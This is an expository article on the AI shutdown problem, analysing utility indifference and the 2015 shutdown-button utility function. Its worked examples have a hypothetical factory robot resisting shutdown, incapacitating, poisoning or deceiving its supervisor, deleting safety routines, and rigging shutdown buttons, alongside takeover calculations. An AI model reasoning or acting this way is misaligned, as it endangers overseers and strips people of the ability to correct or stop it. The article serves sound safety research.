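# Can utility indifference and impact penalties cancel what an AI agent gains by removing its overseers?

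## Why harming an overseer can raise an agent's expected utility

An artificial agent, meaning a system that chooses actions to reach a goal, may reach that goal more reliably once the people able to stop it can no longer do so. Two families of agent designs, utility indifference and impact penalties, are relevant to this problem. Utility indifference gives the agent equal expected utility whether or not a specified intervention, such as a shutdown, happens. An impact penalty deducts from the agent's reward when its actions change the world, or its own options, relative to a baseline such as the result of doing nothing. How much either design helps depends on why the agent gains when people can't stop it.

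In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing imagined keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). This plan needs an overseer (a person able to stop, correct or redirect the machine), a shutdown signal that reaches the machine, whether by button, radio or typed command, and a machine that leaves both alone. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) called an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists correction by its programmers. They found no design that met all their requirements, even for the simple case of a single shutdown button.

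### Expected utility and the off switch

Much of this literature treats the agent as an expected-utility maximizer. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own goal. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the theory's slogan as "choose the act with the highest expected utility".

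*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates the rule with a casino gambler who has a coin flip that pays $100 or $10, worth $55 on average. The house then offers a different bet, with a 75% chance of $90 and a 25% chance of $10. That bet is worth $70 on average, so the gambler takes it, giving up part of the large prize for a better chance of winning it. If the large prize represents a finished task and the small one a shutdown, an agent that reasons the same way will sacrifice some performance on its task to make the shutdown less likely.

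In a 2008 talk to AI researchers, Steve Omohundro gave the example of a chess robot. The robot plays no more chess once someone turns it off, so by its own scoring any action that allows this ranks very low (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, complained that "very smart people" still disputed the argument. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the similar example of a robot sent for coffee, which must disable its off switch because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. Nobody has to program a survival instinct into either robot. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the incentive arises because a rational agent "cannot achieve whatever objective it has been given if it is dead".

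This section assumes that an agent maximizes expected utility. Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would move towards doing so, because other preferences waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles indefinitely and never be better off. The assumption is still restrictive, because, as Clark (2026) notes in *The Veto Variable*, an agent with deliberately incomplete preferences, one that leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, falls outside the argument. Some designers have tried to build such agents.

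### A factory robot and its supervisor

In a hypothetical example, a factory robot gets a utility of 100 if it finishes its task and 0 if someone stops it. A supervisor in the control room can send a shutdown signal, and will do so with probability 0.3. Doing the job in the ordinary way therefore has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70.

The robot has two other options. In option M (harm as a means), it gives up 1 unit of utility to incapacitate the supervisor and then works undisturbed. In option B (harm as a by-product), it switches to a faster process that also fills the control room with fumes. The supervisor collapses and sends no signal, and the time saved raises the utility of the finished task to 102.

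| Route | Worth if nobody stops it | Chance of a stop | Expected utility | Gain over the ordinary route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 0.3 | 70 | – |
| Option M | 99 | 0 | 99 | 29 |
| Option B | 102 | 0 | 102 | 32 |

An expected-utility maximizer picks B. If the faster process were unavailable, it would pick M, even with a supervisor far less likely to stop it. M subtracts 1 from the agent's utility and the task is worth 100, so M is the better choice whenever the chance of a stop exceeds one in a hundred.

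Soares and colleagues proved a general version of the point about M. Under their Theorem 1, if shutting down scores low enough, the agent prefers an action that does worse on the task but lowers the probability that the programmers press the button. With the factory numbers in the theorem's inequality, the robot prefers M whenever being stopped is worth less than about 96.7, and in the example it is worth 0.

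The figure of 0.3 reflects both the overseers' capacity to intervene (the switch exists and someone can throw it) and their propensity to intervene (how likely they are to use it), which Clark treats separately. Options M and B both destroy capacity. A robot could instead reduce propensity by lying to the supervisor about how the job was going. If the lie brought the 0.3 down to zero, it would be worth as much to the robot as the fumes.

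### Two parts of one gain

Of the 32 points that option B adds, 2 are the direct task gain, since the faster process would raise the task's value from 100 to 102 even if nobody were going to intervene. The other 30 are the gain from lost oversight, because the ordinary route is worth 70 with a supervisor who may stop it and would be worth 100 without one. Option M has the same 30-point gain, minus 1 point for carrying it out, and no direct task gain.

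If the speed gain is counted first, while the supervisor can still act, the faster process adds only 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and lost oversight adds 30.6. The total is still 32. Measuring the direct gain as if nobody would have intervened keeps the gain from lost oversight at 30 in both options, which makes them easier to compare.

People usually judge M and B differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that, under this doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause that harm as a means to the same end. An expected-utility calculation doesn't make this distinction. It adds up the values of each action's possible outcomes, weighted by probability, so the 30 points count the same in B as in M, regardless of how anyone would describe the robot's intention.

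Whether the robot "intends" the harm is less clear than the labels suggest. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test based only on an agent's choices. An agent intended an outcome if some alternative action would have been just as good for it, had that action also been guaranteed to bring about the outcome. In the paper's example, a man burns down his garage for the insurance and the fire destroys a neighbour's car. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have set the fire if the car had been certain to burn anyway.

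In the factory example, if the supervisor were certain to be out of action anyway, the ordinary route would be worth 100. That is more than M's 99, so the robot's only reason to choose M is to silence the supervisor. It is still less than B's 102, so the silence in B looks like a side effect. But Ward and colleagues refine their test for decisions made for several reasons, such as a donor's decision to give in order to help others, look good and save tax. Under the refined test, an agent intends the outcomes in the smallest set that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative just as good. For B, that set contains both the time saved and the supervisor's silence, since the ordinary route reaches 102 only with both. By this definition, the robot intends the silence in B as well, even though it would have chosen the faster process for its speed alone.

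In either case, the agent gains 30 points because the overseer is silent. It would gain the same 30 points if a locked door or a jammed radio silenced the overseer without injury.

### A goal with no term for the supervisor

The robot's goal has a term for finishing the task but none for injury to the supervisor, so the poisoning itself neither raises nor lowers the robot's score. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes the general pattern with a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room. An objective that concerns one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment", and an agent optimizing it may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand". Option B would fit this pattern even if the supervisor were asleep and would never have intervened. The robot would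 then gain nothing from removing oversight, but it would still release the fumes to gain 2 points.

A human worker would fill in what an instruction leaves unstated without being told to. In a World Economic Forum interview, transcribed in GoTranscript's *Stuart Russell on AI's Future*, Russell observes that a person asked to fetch coffee does not treat the errand as a life's mission and the only thing that matters. A machine's literal objective does not include this understanding.

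A designer could add a penalty for injuring the supervisor to the agent's goal. In the example, a penalty of more than 29 would defeat M, and one of more than 32 would defeat B. Amodei and colleagues doubt that this can work in general, because a designer would have to foresee and set a penalty for every kind of damage, such as a broken vase. The penalty also wouldn't apply to a robot that gets its 30 points by locking the supervisor out unharmed. Designers have reason to expect such gaps. Soares and colleagues treat the agent's normal utility function, U_N, which it pursues when nobody is shutting it down, as a first attempt that may be wrong, and they include the shutdown signal for cases in which it is.

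### When the gain exists

An agent's gain from removing its overseers equals the probability that they would intervene multiplied by the utility it would lose if they did. If either factor is zero, the agent gains nothing by removing them.

The argument therefore applies only to goals that require the agent to keep operating. A robot whose only task is to light a self-running kiln loses nothing if its supervisor switches it off afterward. Clark excludes such goals, along with those an agent can complete by delegation. Omohundro made an exception for "perverse" goals such as turning oneself off, which he thought irrelevant to most real systems. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers giving an AI the goal of being shut down as a failsafe, so that a system more powerful than its builders expected would use that power to end its own operation. Such an agent has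 no motive to stop someone from shutting it down. But Conitzer points out that it might still do great damage by rearranging the world so that nothing could interfere with its shutdown plan.

The agent must also expect too little benefit from correction to make keeping the overseer worthwhile. The 30 points assume that every job the supervisor stops would otherwise have succeeded. Suppose the robot instead estimates that the stopped jobs would have been worth only 20 on average, because the supervisor tends to notice the ones going wrong. The gain from removing oversight then falls to 0.3 × 20 = 6. If the average is below about 3.3, the gain is too small to justify option M, and if the stopped jobs would have been disasters with negative utility, the robot loses by silencing the supervisor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rely on this possibility, with a robot that is unsure what people want.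 Clark adds that an agent quite certain of its goal can still value an overseer who catches its errors in execution.

David Thorstad challenges this condition most strongly. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he grants that an agent may do better on some goal by staying on, but denies that this settles what it will do, because it may have other goals, including respect for what people want. He also argues that an urgent request to shut down should raise the agent's estimate of the chance that something terrible will happen if it carries on. He says the formal results, including those in Elliott Thornley's *The shutdown problem*, likewise need further assumptions about the agent's beliefs and values before they support a forecast of catastrophe. The objection is sound as far as it goes. The factory robot meets those assumptions because the example gives it one goal and no inclination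 to learn from the supervisor's alarm. The example shows what follows from a narrow goal held with confidence, but it doesn't show how often training will produce one. Clark, who defends the argument, concedes nearly as much, accepting that we can't predict what an agent will do if we know the direction of its incentive but not the size.

Finally, removal has to be feasible without losing the robot too much utility. On the illustrative numbers, if option M is sure to work, it beats the ordinary route as long as carrying it out uses up less than 30 units of utility. If a failed attempt brings certain shutdown, M needs a success rate above 71 per cent to beat the ordinary route.

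An agent's gain from removing its overseers also depends on how much it values future rewards. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an agent that earns a reward r and faces a fixed chance of shutdown at every step. It can remove the threat for good by giving up a one-time amount of reward, C. With a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step and a discount factor of 0.99 (a reward one step later counts for 99 per cent as much), cooperation is worth about 50r and takeover 99r minus C, so takeover is worth more if C is below roughly 49r. The same formulas imply that an agent with a discount factor under about 0.91 gains nothing from takeover even when C is zero, because the rewards it secures come too late. Saklakov assumes that takeover always succeeds, which makes it look better in the comparison.

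For harming an overseer to be an agent's best option, it must also have higher expected utility than milder ways of avoiding shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown because it closes off all further options, but objects that much more argument is needed to get from avoiding shutdown to disempowering people. In the factory example, if jamming the radio lowered the robot's utility by 0.5, the robot would prefer that to M and leave the supervisor unhurt. It would still prefer B to both, because the process that produces the fumes is faster.

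### Three tests for a design

Three questions, put to each design, show how it handles the two parts of the gain and what it leaves undone.

1. Does it remove the gain from lost oversight? Take the 30 points away and option M comes out 1 point worse than the ordinary route, so the robot has no reason to attack. Option B is still 2 points ahead.

2. Does it give a reason against the harm itself? To stop option B, the harm has to cost the robot more than the 2 points it saves in time, and the cost has to apply even when the supervisor would never have intervened. Soares and colleagues list four marks of a corrigible agent: it tolerates correction, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes or builds new systems. None of the four mentions the programmers' health, so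 an agent might pass on all of them and still be dangerous to stand near.

3. Does it give a reason to keep the overseer able to act? Suppose the radio link to the control room fails by accident and the robot could mend it for 1 point. Under the original goal, mending it takes the robot from 100 to 69. With the gain from lost oversight cancelled, the repair still costs 1 and brings nothing in return, so the robot leaves the link dead. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) places the existential danger at the point where people permanently lose the means to revise what AI systems do, and they can lose those means through neglect as well as attack.

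## Armstrong's 2010 proposal: an agent indifferent to the detonator

If the factory robot received 100 even after a stop, it would gain nothing by preventing one. Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), a short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out how to add such a payment to a utility function. The entry *Utility indifference* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, calls it the first technical proposal for solving any part of the corrigibility problem.

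### The person with the detonator

Armstrong's scenario starts with an AI whose motivations its builders do not fully know. They hope it will cooperate, but in case it doesn't, they put someone in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up the AI at the first hint of defection, his term for the AI turning against them. But an AI that knows about the detonator can take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before it defects. Armstrong thought this would be only "a slight extra difficulty" for a superintelligent AI.

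To give destruction the same utility as a successful defection, the builders would need to know how much utility the AI gets from defecting. If they knew that, they could set it to zero or minus infinity and would not need the explosives. Armstrong wanted a correction that people could apply to a utility function too complicated for them to understand.

### Building the modified utility

In a blog post on the same idea, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, Armstrong puts a random device between the button and the explosives. Pressing the button makes the device output X, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The explosives go off only if X is 1, and the builders set p very close to 1.

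Let u be the agent's original utility function, which gives a number to every possible world, meaning a complete history from start to finish. In some worlds nobody presses the button and X never happens. Armstrong sorts the remaining worlds into groups, so that all the worlds in a group have exactly the same history up to X. He then splits each group E into E₁, the worlds where X turns out to be 1, and E₀, the worlds where it turns out to be 0. U(E₁) and U(E₀) are the average utilities of the two halves, weighted by probability. The new utility function, v, is:

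- v = u in every world where X never happens, and in every world in E₀
- v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀) in every world in E₁

The compensating term added to u in E₁, −U(E₁) + U(E₀), is the same for every world in E₁, so the average of v over E₁ is U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) = U(E₀). The average of v over E₀ is also U(E₀), because v and u are identical there. Moving probability between E₀ and E₁ therefore doesn't change the agent's expected utility. This holds for every history leading up to X, so the agent makes the same decisions before X whatever the value of p.

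Suppose the builders fit the device to the factory supervisor's shutdown signal. The figures are again illustrative. Once the supervisor has sent the signal, the robot finishes its job and gets 100 if X is 0, and it stops and gets 0 if X is 1. The compensating term is −0 + 100, so a stop is now worth 100 too. The value of the ordinary route rises from 70 to 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 100 = 100, which beats option M's 99 but not option B's 102.

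Grouping worlds by shared history fixes a fault in Armstrong's first attempt, which used one average for all the X = 1 worlds and another for all the X = 0 worlds. According to *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed that new information could break the indifference. Suppose there are four equally likely worlds, two with X = 0, worth 2 and 0, and two with X = 1, worth 0 each. The averages are 1 and 0, so the correction raises both X = 1 worlds to 1. If the agent then learns something that rules out the X = 0 world worth 0 and one of the X = 1 worlds, the remaining worlds are worth 2 if X = 0 and 1 if X = 1, so the agent is no longer indifferent. Grouping by shared history prevents this because anything the agent can observe before X is determined holds in both the X = 0 and X = 1 worlds of a group.

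A commenter on the post thought an agent indifferent to dying could still exploit the scheme by buying a lottery ticket and arranging its own death if the ticket lost. It would survive only in worlds where it had won, so the compensation for dying would seem to be worth a lottery win. The reply was that the agent can set off the detonator only after the draw. By then the ticket has lost whether X is 1 or 0, so the agent gets the utility of having lost in both cases. The commenter agreed.

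### Why X should be a chance event

Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement for X or, failing that, a coin toss in a chaotic environment. One reason is that p should stay constant. If X is random only because the agent lacks information, the agent may work out the result in advance.

His other reason is that the formula fails if X = 0 becomes impossible. U(E₀) is a total divided by the probability of E₀, so when that probability is zero, the calculation is zero divided by zero. The compensating term is then undefined, and the agent's behaviour depends on how its code handles the error. A button wired straight to the explosives would have this problem from the start, so the builders have to accept that the detonator will sometimes fail, which happens on one press in a thousand if p is 0.999.

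An agent with utility v behaves as if X will always be 0, though it knows that the explosives work. One commenter suggested changing the agent's beliefs instead, by assigning the X = 1 worlds a probability of zero. Armstrong agreed that the behaviour would be the same, but he disliked making an AI believe impossible things. He also had milder uses in mind, such as a question-answering AI whose answers are, very rarely, deleted by a quantum device before anyone reads them. After a deletion, an AI with edited beliefs would know that something impossible had happened.

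Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, proved a related result about what they call "effective disbelief". They call an event unriggable if nothing the agent does can change its probability. Suppose an agent gets a fixed reward c whenever an unriggable event Z happens, and its usual reward otherwise. Its expected reward is P(Z) × c + (1 − P(Z)) × (its expected reward if Z does not happen). The agent's choices affect only the last factor, so it acts exactly like an agent that thinks Z is impossible. The result of a quantum device is unriggable, but the supervisor's decision to send a signal is not, since option M changes its probability.

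### Would the agent leave the explosives alone?

Armstrong accepts that an indifferent AI might defect, but argues that it would then probably ignore the explosives, because a plan that leaves them alone is simpler and less likely to fail. In the blog post's example, defection has a 1 per cent chance of failing if the AI leaves the observer alone and a 2 per cent chance if it takes control of the observer first. Because the indifferent AI values an explosion as much as success, leaving the observer alone gives it a 99 per cent chance of the full payoff, compared with 98 per cent if it takes control. It therefore defects openly, and the observer almost certainly blows it up.

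This argument works only if interference leaves the agent worse off. Option M leaves the robot 1 unit worse off, and only that loss protects the supervisor. Without it, the robot would be indifferent between attacking and not attacking. With option B, the simplest plan is the harmful one, because keeping the fumes out of the control room would take extra work. The modified utility removes a motive for interfering with the supervisor, but it gives the robot no reason to protect anyone.

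In a forum discussion of the report, *Utility Indifference (2010) by FHI researcher*, Armstrong acknowledged that indifference would "not at all" stop the AI from defecting. The AI would treat the detonator as "an inert lump" and go after the nuclear missiles or the president first. The person in the shed with the explosives would be low on its list, "maybe low enough" that they could react in time.

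The explosives also stop working as a threat. Suppose a reckless shortcut would raise the value of the factory robot's finished job to 101 but double the chance of a stop to 0.6. Under the original utility function, the shortcut is worth 0.4 × 101 = 40.4 and the ordinary route 70, so the robot takes the ordinary route. Under v, the shortcut is worth 101 and the ordinary route 100, so the robot takes the shortcut. Armstrong suggested restoring the threat with a second batch of explosives to which the AI is not indifferent. That would deter the AI but also give it a reason to seize the second batch.

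Another participant pointed out that the AI would make no preparations for being destroyed. It might start flying an aircraft or running a nuclear plant even when it knew that someone was about to blow it up. Armstrong replied that this was "still better than letting it take over".

### Interventions that the indifference does not cover

The compensation applies to only one named event. Suppose there is also a 0.1 probability that the supervisor cuts the factory's power, and the builders have not put a chance device on that switch. The robot gets no compensation for a power cut, so keeping the supervisor is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90. Option M is worth 99, because an incapacitated supervisor can't reach the switch, so the robot still gains 9 by attacking.

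A commenter on *AI indifference through utility manipulation* objected that an AI that ignored the explosives would still avoid alarming the observer, who might telephone the power plant or press a button the AI didn't know about. The commenter expected the AI to seem cooperative until it could survive every human countermeasure, when the explosives would hardly matter. Armstrong conceded that the explosives might make "little difference - but maybe some", since the AI might spend time on the other countermeasures first, giving people a chance to respond.

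A backup can also undo the compensation for the event that the builders did cover. U(E₀) is the agent's expected utility after the device has failed, and a supervisor whose signal fails is likely to try another way to stop the agent. Suppose the supervisor sends the signal with probability 0.3, as before, and cuts the power only if the robot keeps running. If the device works 999 times in 1,000, the supervisor will almost never need the power switch. But the power is cut in every world where the device fails, so U(E₀) is 0 and the robot gets no compensation for a stop. The ordinary route is worth 70 again, and option M is 29 points better. To prevent this, the builders would have to cover the backup as well.

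The proposal also doesn't compensate for losses that arise before X. Suppose the robot has to pause while the device produces its result, and loses 5 units by pausing. After a signal, the robot then gets 95 whether X is 0 or 1, so the ordinary route is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 95 = 98.5, which is less than option M's 99. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a similar problem with a "very naive" form of indifference, which gives an agent that shuts down whatever it would expect to receive once it has reached the state where the button is. The agent can still have an incentive to avoid reaching that state, or to turn itself into an agent without a button. The paper suggests giving the agent what it would expect to receive if it avoided shutdown altogether.

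More recent work defines the problem more broadly. Thorstad writes of shutdown "requests", which people may make by pressing a button or in some other way. To cover every such request with Armstrong's method, the builders would have to identify in advance every way of making one and attach a chance device to each. It is hard to see how they would do that for a spoken order to stop.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

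Armstrong calls the change from u to v a filter. Applying it a second time changes nothing, because v is already indifferent to X. He wanted people to check that a self-improving AI kept the filter, and he thought this would be easier if the filter were a separate, central piece of code. People could also test the filter on any set of worlds they could tell apart, by checking that v has the same average when X = 1 as when X = 0.

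Sorting worlds into groups is harder to check. Armstrong doubted that humans could do it and thought that leaving it to the AI could be dangerous. But he showed that the sorting can begin with coarse groups, which the agent can refine later without spoiling the earlier calculations. Some readers of his blog post objected that an AI's utility function might not be a separable piece of code, and that anyone able to inspect it could check whether it favoured good outcomes. He replied that people can know what a utility function is without knowing whether they would like its results.

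He expected that an AI with the filter would normally keep it through each rewrite, but he warned that "this assumption is not automatically true". The AI might also keep the filter and change something else, for example by raising the utility of defecting in worlds where X never happens. Suppose the factory robot adds 5 units to every world in which the supervisor sends no signal. The ordinary route is then worth 0.7 × 105 + 0.3 × 100 = 103.5, and option M is worth 104. The robot is still indifferent to the device's result, but it attacks the supervisor so that no signal reaches the device.

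Armstrong was more optimistic about new AIs the agent might build. In the forum discussion he asked why an AI would want its "siblings" to care about something it did not care about itself. But an indifferent agent has no reason to make them stoppable either. Arbital describes a flaw that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein found in a version where the agent switches to a second goal, such as shutting down safely, once someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues studied an agent of this kind in 2015. The compensating term subtracts whatever the agent expects to achieve under the second goal. If the agent does something that would make its shutdown go badly, the compensation rises to match, so the agent loses nothing.

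Suppose the second goal gives the factory robot 5 units of utility for setting down its load safely after a stop and 0 for dropping it, and keeping the set-down routine in its code lowers its utility by 0.1. The compensation brings the value of a stop to 100 with or without the routine, so the robot deletes the routine to gain 0.1. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a later method for modifying any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts shutdown, needs a separate extension to cover new agents that an AI creates.

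## The 2015 shutdown-button function: what it cancels and what it leaves

Armstrong's 2010 method covers an agent that a chance device either destroys or spares. An ordinary off switch is a harder case, because the agent has to stop safely whenever someone tells it to. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Armstrong and colleagues looked for one utility function that would make an agent pursue its task until someone pressed a shutdown button, and pursue a safe shutdown after that. They studied the button as a small, formal case of the general problem of correcting an agent, and did not expect engineers to fit real agents with one.

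### Three steps and five requirements

In the 2015 model, the agent first takes an action, a₁. The programmers then either press the button or don't, and the agent observes which. The agent then takes a second action, a₂, which may be to shut down. The agent has a probability of a press for each possible first action, so it can work out how its choice affects the programmers' decision. For the factory robot, a₁ is the choice between the ordinary route, option M and option B, and a₂ is the choice between stopping and carrying on.

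The programmers start with two utility functions. U_N, the normal one, scores the agent's work on its task, and U_S scores how well it shuts down. They have to combine the two into a single function, U, that meets five requirements:

1. After a press, U gives the agent an incentive to shut down.
2. U gives the agent no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
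4. The agent builds subagents (other systems that it creates or directs) and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

### Why a fixed shutdown reward fails

A few lines of code that swap one utility function for the other when someone presses the button will fail with a capable agent, as explained in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, a page on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Until the swap, the agent still ranks futures by its first function, so it tries to prevent the press, and if it can edit its own code, it deletes the lines that make the swap.

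Soares and colleagues instead began with a single function that covers both cases. It equals U_N if nobody presses the button and gives a fixed reward, c, for shutting down if somebody does. The size of c would make no difference to an agent that had only U_S, since shutting down would rank above carrying on whether c was 10 or 1,000. Once U_S is combined with U_N, c also determines whether the agent does better if the button is pressed or if it isn't.

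If c is too low, the agent will give up reward to avoid a press. For the factory robot, "too low" means below about 96.7, the figure from Theorem 1. Theorem 2 shows that if c is too high, the agent will give up reward to cause a press. Suppose the robot can make the supervisor certain to stop it by swinging its arm at the control-room window. Doing so is worth c, and the ordinary route is worth 70 + 0.3c, so the robot swings its arm if c is above 100. A reward between 96.7 and 100 avoids both problems, but the range shrinks as the robot loses less by interfering. If it lost 0.1 by taking option M instead of 1, the lower limit would be about 99.7.

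*Corrigibility Transformation* shows both failures in a simple grid world. An agent has to reach a target, and on the way it crosses a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. If the designers penalize the agent for refusing requests, it detours to a button that disables the requests. If they reward it for accepting requests, it loops back over the tile to trigger more.

Soares and colleagues thought that too high a reward for shutdown could be very dangerous. An agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately cause harm so that its programmers press it. Thorstad leaves the ban on causing a shutdown out of his version of the problem, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage people to stop it. His argument concerns an agent that draws attention to a danger it already poses. It doesn't make a large reward any safer, because the reward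 can give the agent a reason to create the danger.

A fixed reward also becomes outdated when the agent learns something new, as the correction in Armstrong's first attempt did. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates this problem with a casino game. A blue box holds $100 if a hidden coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails, and a red box holds $50. The player gets the red box if someone presses a button and the blue box otherwise. Before seeing the coin, the player has no reason to care whether anyone presses the button. After seeing it, the player wants someone to press the button if the coin landed tails and wants to stop them if it landed heads.

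Thornley's *The shutdown problem* describes this sensitivity as a general property of indifference. If an agent is indifferent between two options, any improvement to one, however small, makes the agent strictly prefer it. To keep an agent indifferent, its designers therefore need a reward that changes whenever its prospects do.

### Deriving the compensating term

Soares and colleagues replaced the fixed reward with a compensating term, f(a₁), that depends on the agent's first action:

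- U = U_N if nobody presses the button
- U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does

Write E[U_N | no press; a₁] for the average of U_N over the outcomes in which nobody presses the button, weighted by probability, given that the agent has taken the action a₁. The agent is indifferent if both cases have the same average:

E[U_N | no press; a₁] = E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁)

Rearranging gives the compensating term:

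f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The function's first part adds the utility the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button, so the agent has no reason to prevent a press. The second part subtracts the utility the agent expects from shutting down, so it has no reason to cause a press.

By the time the agent chooses its second action, f(a₁) is a constant. Adding the same number to every option doesn't change which is best, so after a press the agent picks the action that scores highest on U_S. This is Theorem 3, and it means the function meets the first requirement. It also means the definition isn't circular, even though f depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which contains f.

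Now let q be the probability of a press after a₁. The agent's expected utility is:

(1 − q) × E[U_N | no press; a₁] + q × (E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁))

f is chosen so that the bracket after q equals E[U_N | no press; a₁]. Both cases therefore have the same value, so q drops out and the expression reduces to that value. The agent ranks its first actions by this quantity alone (Theorem 4). It chooses exactly as a U_N-maximizer would if it believed nobody would press the button (Theorem 5).

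The formula is short because the model has only three steps. An agent that acts and observes many times would need a separate bonus and deduction for every possible history of actions and observations.

### The factory robot with the compensating term

Suppose, as an illustration, that U_S gives the factory robot 0 for stopping. The function then produces the same scores as Armstrong's device:

| Route | Chance of a press | U_N if nobody presses | Compensating term | Expected utility |
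|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Option M | 0 | 99 | never paid | 99 |
| Option B | 0 | 102 | never paid | 102 |

The supervisor's signal now stops the robot every time. Option B no longer gains 30 points from lost oversight, but it still wins by the 2 points it gains directly on the task. This result follows from the fifth requirement, which requires the agent to maximize U_N, a function with no term for the supervisor.

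The robot refuses option M only as long as a working supervisor doesn't hinder its job. Suppose the supervisor makes routine radio calls that slow the job down, and without them the finished job would be worth 1.5 more. Option M is then worth 100 − 1 + 1.5 = 100.5, and the robot attacks. It now harms the supervisor to save time, and the compensating term doesn't cancel that incentive.

### Harms that only the shutdown function counts

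By Theorem 6, a designer cannot protect the supervisor through U_S, for example by giving a shutdown a very low score if the supervisor has been hurt. The theorem generalizes the flaw that led the robot to delete its set-down routine. Suppose one first action is better by U_N if nobody presses the button, and another is better by U_S if somebody does. The agent picks the one that is better by U_N, however small its advantage under U_N and however large its disadvantage under U_S.

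Suppose the robot can use a process that raises the value of the finished job from 100 to 100.1 but gives off fumes that injure the supervisor. The injured supervisor can still send the signal, and the probability of it remains 0.3. The designer has set U_S at 0 for a stop if the supervisor is unhurt and at −1,000 if the supervisor is injured. If the robot uses the process, the compensating term is 100.1 − (−1,000) = 1,100.1, so a stop is worth −1,000 + 1,100.1 = 100.1. The compensation cancels the whole penalty, and the robot uses the process because it gains 0.1 by doing so.

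An indifferent agent also gives up nothing to prepare for the shutdown button being pressed. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* describes a hypothetical AI that coordinates drones around the world. People would want it to land the drones before shutting down, but an indifferent AI would give up nothing in advance to make a safe landing possible.

Soares and colleagues worried most about what this means for subagents. In their example, an agent starts a construction project and writes the software that will control the heavy machinery. The agent could make the machines halt safely when someone presses the button. If adding this feature takes any extra time or computing power, the agent leaves it out, even if U_S severely penalizes machines that keep running.

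*Corrigibility* treats this flaw as harder to repair than the others because it comes from the balancing itself. Before a press, the agent must behave exactly like a U_N-maximizer under the fifth requirement, which means spending nothing on obedient machinery, but the fourth requires it to spend something. Telling the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else would not help either, since it might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. The paper leaves open how much an agent should spend.

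The 2015 paper also leaves open what U_S should contain. If a construction agent stops every machine as soon as the signal arrives, it may endanger people nearby. If it must first dismantle unfinished structures, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days.

### Managing the news

Theorem 4 seems to show that the function meets the second and third requirements, since the agent will not accept a lower expected utility given no press, E[U_N | no press], to change the chance of a press. But the agent can raise this expected utility by changing which outcomes end in a press.

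In the paper's example, the agent gets 10 from U_N if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss or build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. If it watches, the toss is independent of whether the button is pressed, and the agent's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The average of U_N over those outcomes is 10, so the agent builds the arm. The coin still lands tails half the time, and when it does, the agent shuts down and receives compensation of 10, as if the coin had landed heads.

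The same reasoning works for any outcome, however unlikely. An agent could take a gamble and arrange for the button to be pressed unless the gamble pays off. Armstrong's chance device prevents this, because the agent can't make the device's random output depend on the coin.

Soares and colleagues compared the behaviour to evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good the news of having taken them would be, whether or not the actions cause the good outcome. The philosopher David Lewis criticized that theory in 1981 as "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem, and later versions of indifference used this idea.

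The hidden-coin story in *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* differs from the flaw it is meant to explain. The casino player wants to interfere because the $50 stays the same after the coin comes into view. In the 2015 paper's example, the compensation is always up to date, and the agent exploits the way U calculates it. Arbital describes a more similar flaw in a design that gives the two cases fixed weights, 75 per cent for no press and 25 per cent for a press. Suppose an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. The AI commits itself to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. It then acts as if the chance of an impact had fallen to 25 per cent.

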